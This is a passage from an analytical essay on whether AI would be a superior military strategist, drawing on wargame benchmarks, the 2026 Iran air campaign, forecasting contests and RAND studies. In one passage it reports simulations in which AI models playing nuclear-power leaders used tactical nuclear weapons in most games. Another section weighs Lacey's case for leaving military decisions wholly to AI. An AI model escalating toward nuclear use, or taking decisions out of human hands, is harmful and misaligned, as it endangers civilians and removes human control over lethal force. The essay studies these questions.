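Wargames come closer to testing strategy, because an opponent responds. General-purpose language models have had mixed results in them. In *WGSR-Bench* (2025), an agent built on a language model played 13 military scenarios against demonstration opponents and won about 40 per cent of its games. In four scenarios it never beat the red side but beat the blue side in 70 to 100 per cent of games. Red probably started those scenarios in a much stronger position, which the agent couldn't overcome.

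That result is more than a year old, and models have improved a great deal since. But people also did better than language models in a May 2026 tournament of Colonel Blotto, a game in which each player divides a fixed force among several battlefields and wins those where they have sent more troops. *Not Yet* (2026) reports that the best human entries concentrated troops on five battlefields and kept smaller forces on four others. The models' entries were plausible but less well suited to what the other players did.

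The Blotto result suggests that a model without the kind of practice that the Stratego program Ataraxos had can produce strategic-sounding reasoning and still misjudge its opponents. How well a future model would do in a war depends on whether general ability can make up for the limited practice available.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three leading AI models play the leaders of nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games and threatened strategic nuclear attack in 76 per cent. An earlier comparison that Payne cites found language models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Because nobody dies in a simulation, the models may have treated the crisis as a game to win, and these results can't show what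 they would advise in a real one. The results do suggest that a model could be skilled at outmanoeuvring an opponent but lack good sense about when to stop.

The defence analyst John Arquilla, in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, describes a wargame more favourable to AI. At Fort Benning in 2019, a small defending force that used an AI to manage its scouting and surveillance soundly defeated a far larger attacking force that relied on humans for scouting. Pessimists predict this kind of result, but the small force was defending and its advantage came from better scouting throughout the battle, so the game doesn't isolate the value of a better general.

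### The war on Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. AI helped combine intelligence, rank targets and assemble the aircraft and weapons for each strike, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026).

Arquilla argues that the campaign failed for the same reason as earlier ones. The United States dropped more bombs on North Vietnam than on Nazi Germany and lost the war. In Afghanistan in 2001, the Taliban held out through weeks of strategic bombing and fell only after American aircraft switched to supporting local fighters. Arquilla writes that Air Force generals hoped AI would finally make strategic bombing work, but Iran did not submit. His *In Iran, air power fails America once again* had made much the same case in April.

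Arquilla also blames the pursuit of speed for some of the civilian deaths. On the first day, a strike on an elementary school killed 150 people, including 120 children. The targeting data predated the school, which had opened a decade earlier, and nobody checked it against recent satellite pictures. Arquilla calculates that at 500 targets a day, each would get just under three minutes. That assumes the staff handled targets one at a time. If 50 officers had shared the work around the clock, each target could have had more than two hours. But the officers who approved the strike on the school evidently did not check the data in the time they had.

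The strongest counterargument is that AI did what its users asked. Lacey credits Maven with making so many strikes possible so quickly, and RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* says humans alone could not have managed the reported first-day pace of over 1,000 targets. On this account, the AI succeeded at targeting, and the mistake was believing that destroying targets would produce a settlement. More than three months after the war began, the moderator of the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI, Drones, and the War in Iran* described something like a ceasefire that both sides kept testing.

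Arquilla could accept most of this. He thinks AI is very useful for maintenance, supply and scouting, and above all for small drones. Ukraine builds thousands more drones than it has trained operators for, so one person often guides several towards the battle and lets AI take over for the final attack. AI also completes the attack when Russian jamming cuts the radio link. Arquilla says this has helped slow the far more numerous Russians to a lower daily rate of advance than the British had on the Somme in 1916. Mines, artillery and ordinary drones have also slowed the Russians, so it is unclear how much AI has contributed.

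The Iran war is weak evidence about how much advantage a superhuman strategist would have. Human leaders chose to start the war and to fight it mainly from the air, and the AI had no authority to advise against either choice. Nobody can compare the war with the same war fought without AI. The United States was also by far the stronger side, so the war couldn't show whether a better strategist can make up for weaker forces. Iran reportedly had some AI help too. The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* describes Iranian strikes on sites that had appeared in a Chinese company's AI-labelled satellite pictures.

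Both readings also predicted much the same result. An optimist might have given a 90 per cent chance that faster targeting would fail to make Iran submit. A pessimist, who thinks a superhuman strategist would be decisive but knows that Maven isn't one, might have said 80 per cent. After that result, someone who began with even odds between the two readings should give the optimist's only 53 per cent (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8)). The war is also some evidence against the view that material settles everything, because the side with far more of it did not get what it wanted.

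### Forecasting real events

Forecasting contests test something closer to a strategist's judgement than targeting does. The questions concern real events, including wars and elections, which nobody can practise on in a simulator. The website Metaculus runs the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and AI systems, with about fifty questions a season. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that humans took the first two places in the spring 2026 contest and an AI came third. The summer contest was the first that an AI won. A human was still second on 20 August, but AI systems held the top two places when the contest ended in September, the news agency AFP reported.

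Luck plays a large part in who comes first over fifty questions. Metaculus's comparison between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots is more informative. In the summer of 2026 the professionals came out ahead by 0.26 points a question, which Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, treats as no evidence of a real difference. They had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in the spring of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion in July from a separate set of questions. Robert de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, and has changed his mind. (He works with a company that makes AI forecasters.)

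A tie between human and machine forecasters could mean that both have reached a ceiling. Some of what decides an election or a battle hasn't happened yet when the forecast is made, so even a perfect reasoner would often be wrong. If the best humans already predict nearly everything that can be predicted, a much more intelligent machine would do hardly any better. That would support the optimist's case, because a strategist who can't foresee events much better than a good human analyst has to gamble about as often.

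The tie could equally have been measured while AI was passing from much worse than humans to much better. Chess programs were once about as strong as the world champion, and a few years later they were far stronger.

We can't tell from the scores which it is. The bots gained almost 19 points between mid-2025 and the spring of 2026 but only one more by the summer, as they would if they were reaching a ceiling. But Wilson's figures imply a standard error of about three points, so the bots could really have been six points ahead in the summer or six behind. They could have improved by several points since the spring without the scores showing it.

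Other evidence for a ceiling on forecasting accuracy is mixed. *The Copier Line* examined 527 forecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's questions and found none who demonstrably beat the market price they could see, which fits a ceiling. But markets exist mostly for questions that many people have already studied, and a general has no market price for what the enemy will do tomorrow. In Wilson's results, the four best individual forecasters were all human, so unless they were lucky, the best bots still had room to improve. Averaging the professionals' and bots' forecasts would be a useful test. If the average clearly beat both groups, neither could have been at the ceiling.

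Even a true ceiling on forecasting would limit a strategist less than a forecaster, who has to answer the questions he gets. A strategist can choose plans that work under several futures, or cut a railway line so that he has fewer enemy options to predict. But unlike a forecaster, he faces an enemy who will try to mislead him. RAID identified only four of the nine feints its opponents attempted, and the human staff identified three.

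### Who would give the orders

Lacey expects AI to take over military operations entirely, at least in the decisive opening battles. His argument depends on artificial general intelligence, which he thinks will arrive by 2035 at the latest. He argues that a force whose people approve each decision, or even just supervise, would then lose to one that leaves the decisions to AI. Humans would still set the commander's intent, a statement of what the operation is for, so he thinks officers will need to understand war more deeply than ever.

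This is convincing for missile defence, where a person may have only seconds to decide, but less so for a whole war. By Lacey's figures, AI had already made American targeting about fifty times faster, and the war on Iran still dragged on. An enemy with equally fast AI might have punished any slowness more severely than Iran could, but it would have needed enough missiles and drones to keep up that pace for more than a few weeks.

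*Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026), by the strategic theorist M.L.R. Smith in Military Strategy Magazine, asks whether strategic judgement can remain exclusively human. Smith defines strategy as working out how means relate to political ends when other people respond and much is uncertain. He argues that AI is making the analysis this requires easy, so the ability to produce a sophisticated assessment may no longer distinguish an expert. Judgement would then matter more. He distinguishes judgement from intelligence, which he defines as the capacity to gather and reason from information, but he doesn't define judgement as exclusively human.

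The forecasting results suggest that AI can do at least part of what we call judgement. Estimating how likely a government is to give in after a month of bombing is a forecasting problem, and the best AI systems are now about as good at such problems as professional forecasters. Deciding how many deaths a concession would be worth is different, because no later event can show that the answer was right. People may want to keep that decision even if a machine reasons about it better than they do. Lacey's officers would have to make it before the fighting starts, in an order broad enough to cover situations they haven't imagined.

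RAND, a research organisation that advises the US military, has studied what AI might change if both sides have it. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) examines quantity against quality, hiding against finding, central against decentralised command, and cyber attack against cyber defence. It concludes that the United States should use AI to support large numbers, deception, resilient networks and "mission command", in which leaders set the aim and subordinates decide how to achieve it. This leaves more to people on the spot than Lacey would, although Lacey also wants commanders to make their purpose clear in advance.

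The advice about numbers goes against decades of American reliance on a few very expensive weapons. ScienceBlog's *Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes RAND's example of 950 cheap drones that defeat a force of better ones, according to a mathematical model from the time of the First World War. The model appears to be Lanchester's, which has fitted real battles poorly, so the example is more useful as an illustration than as a prediction. But Ukraine's shortage of drone operators shows how AI could make numbers matter more, because a country that no longer needs a trained pilot for every drone can use as many as its factories can build.
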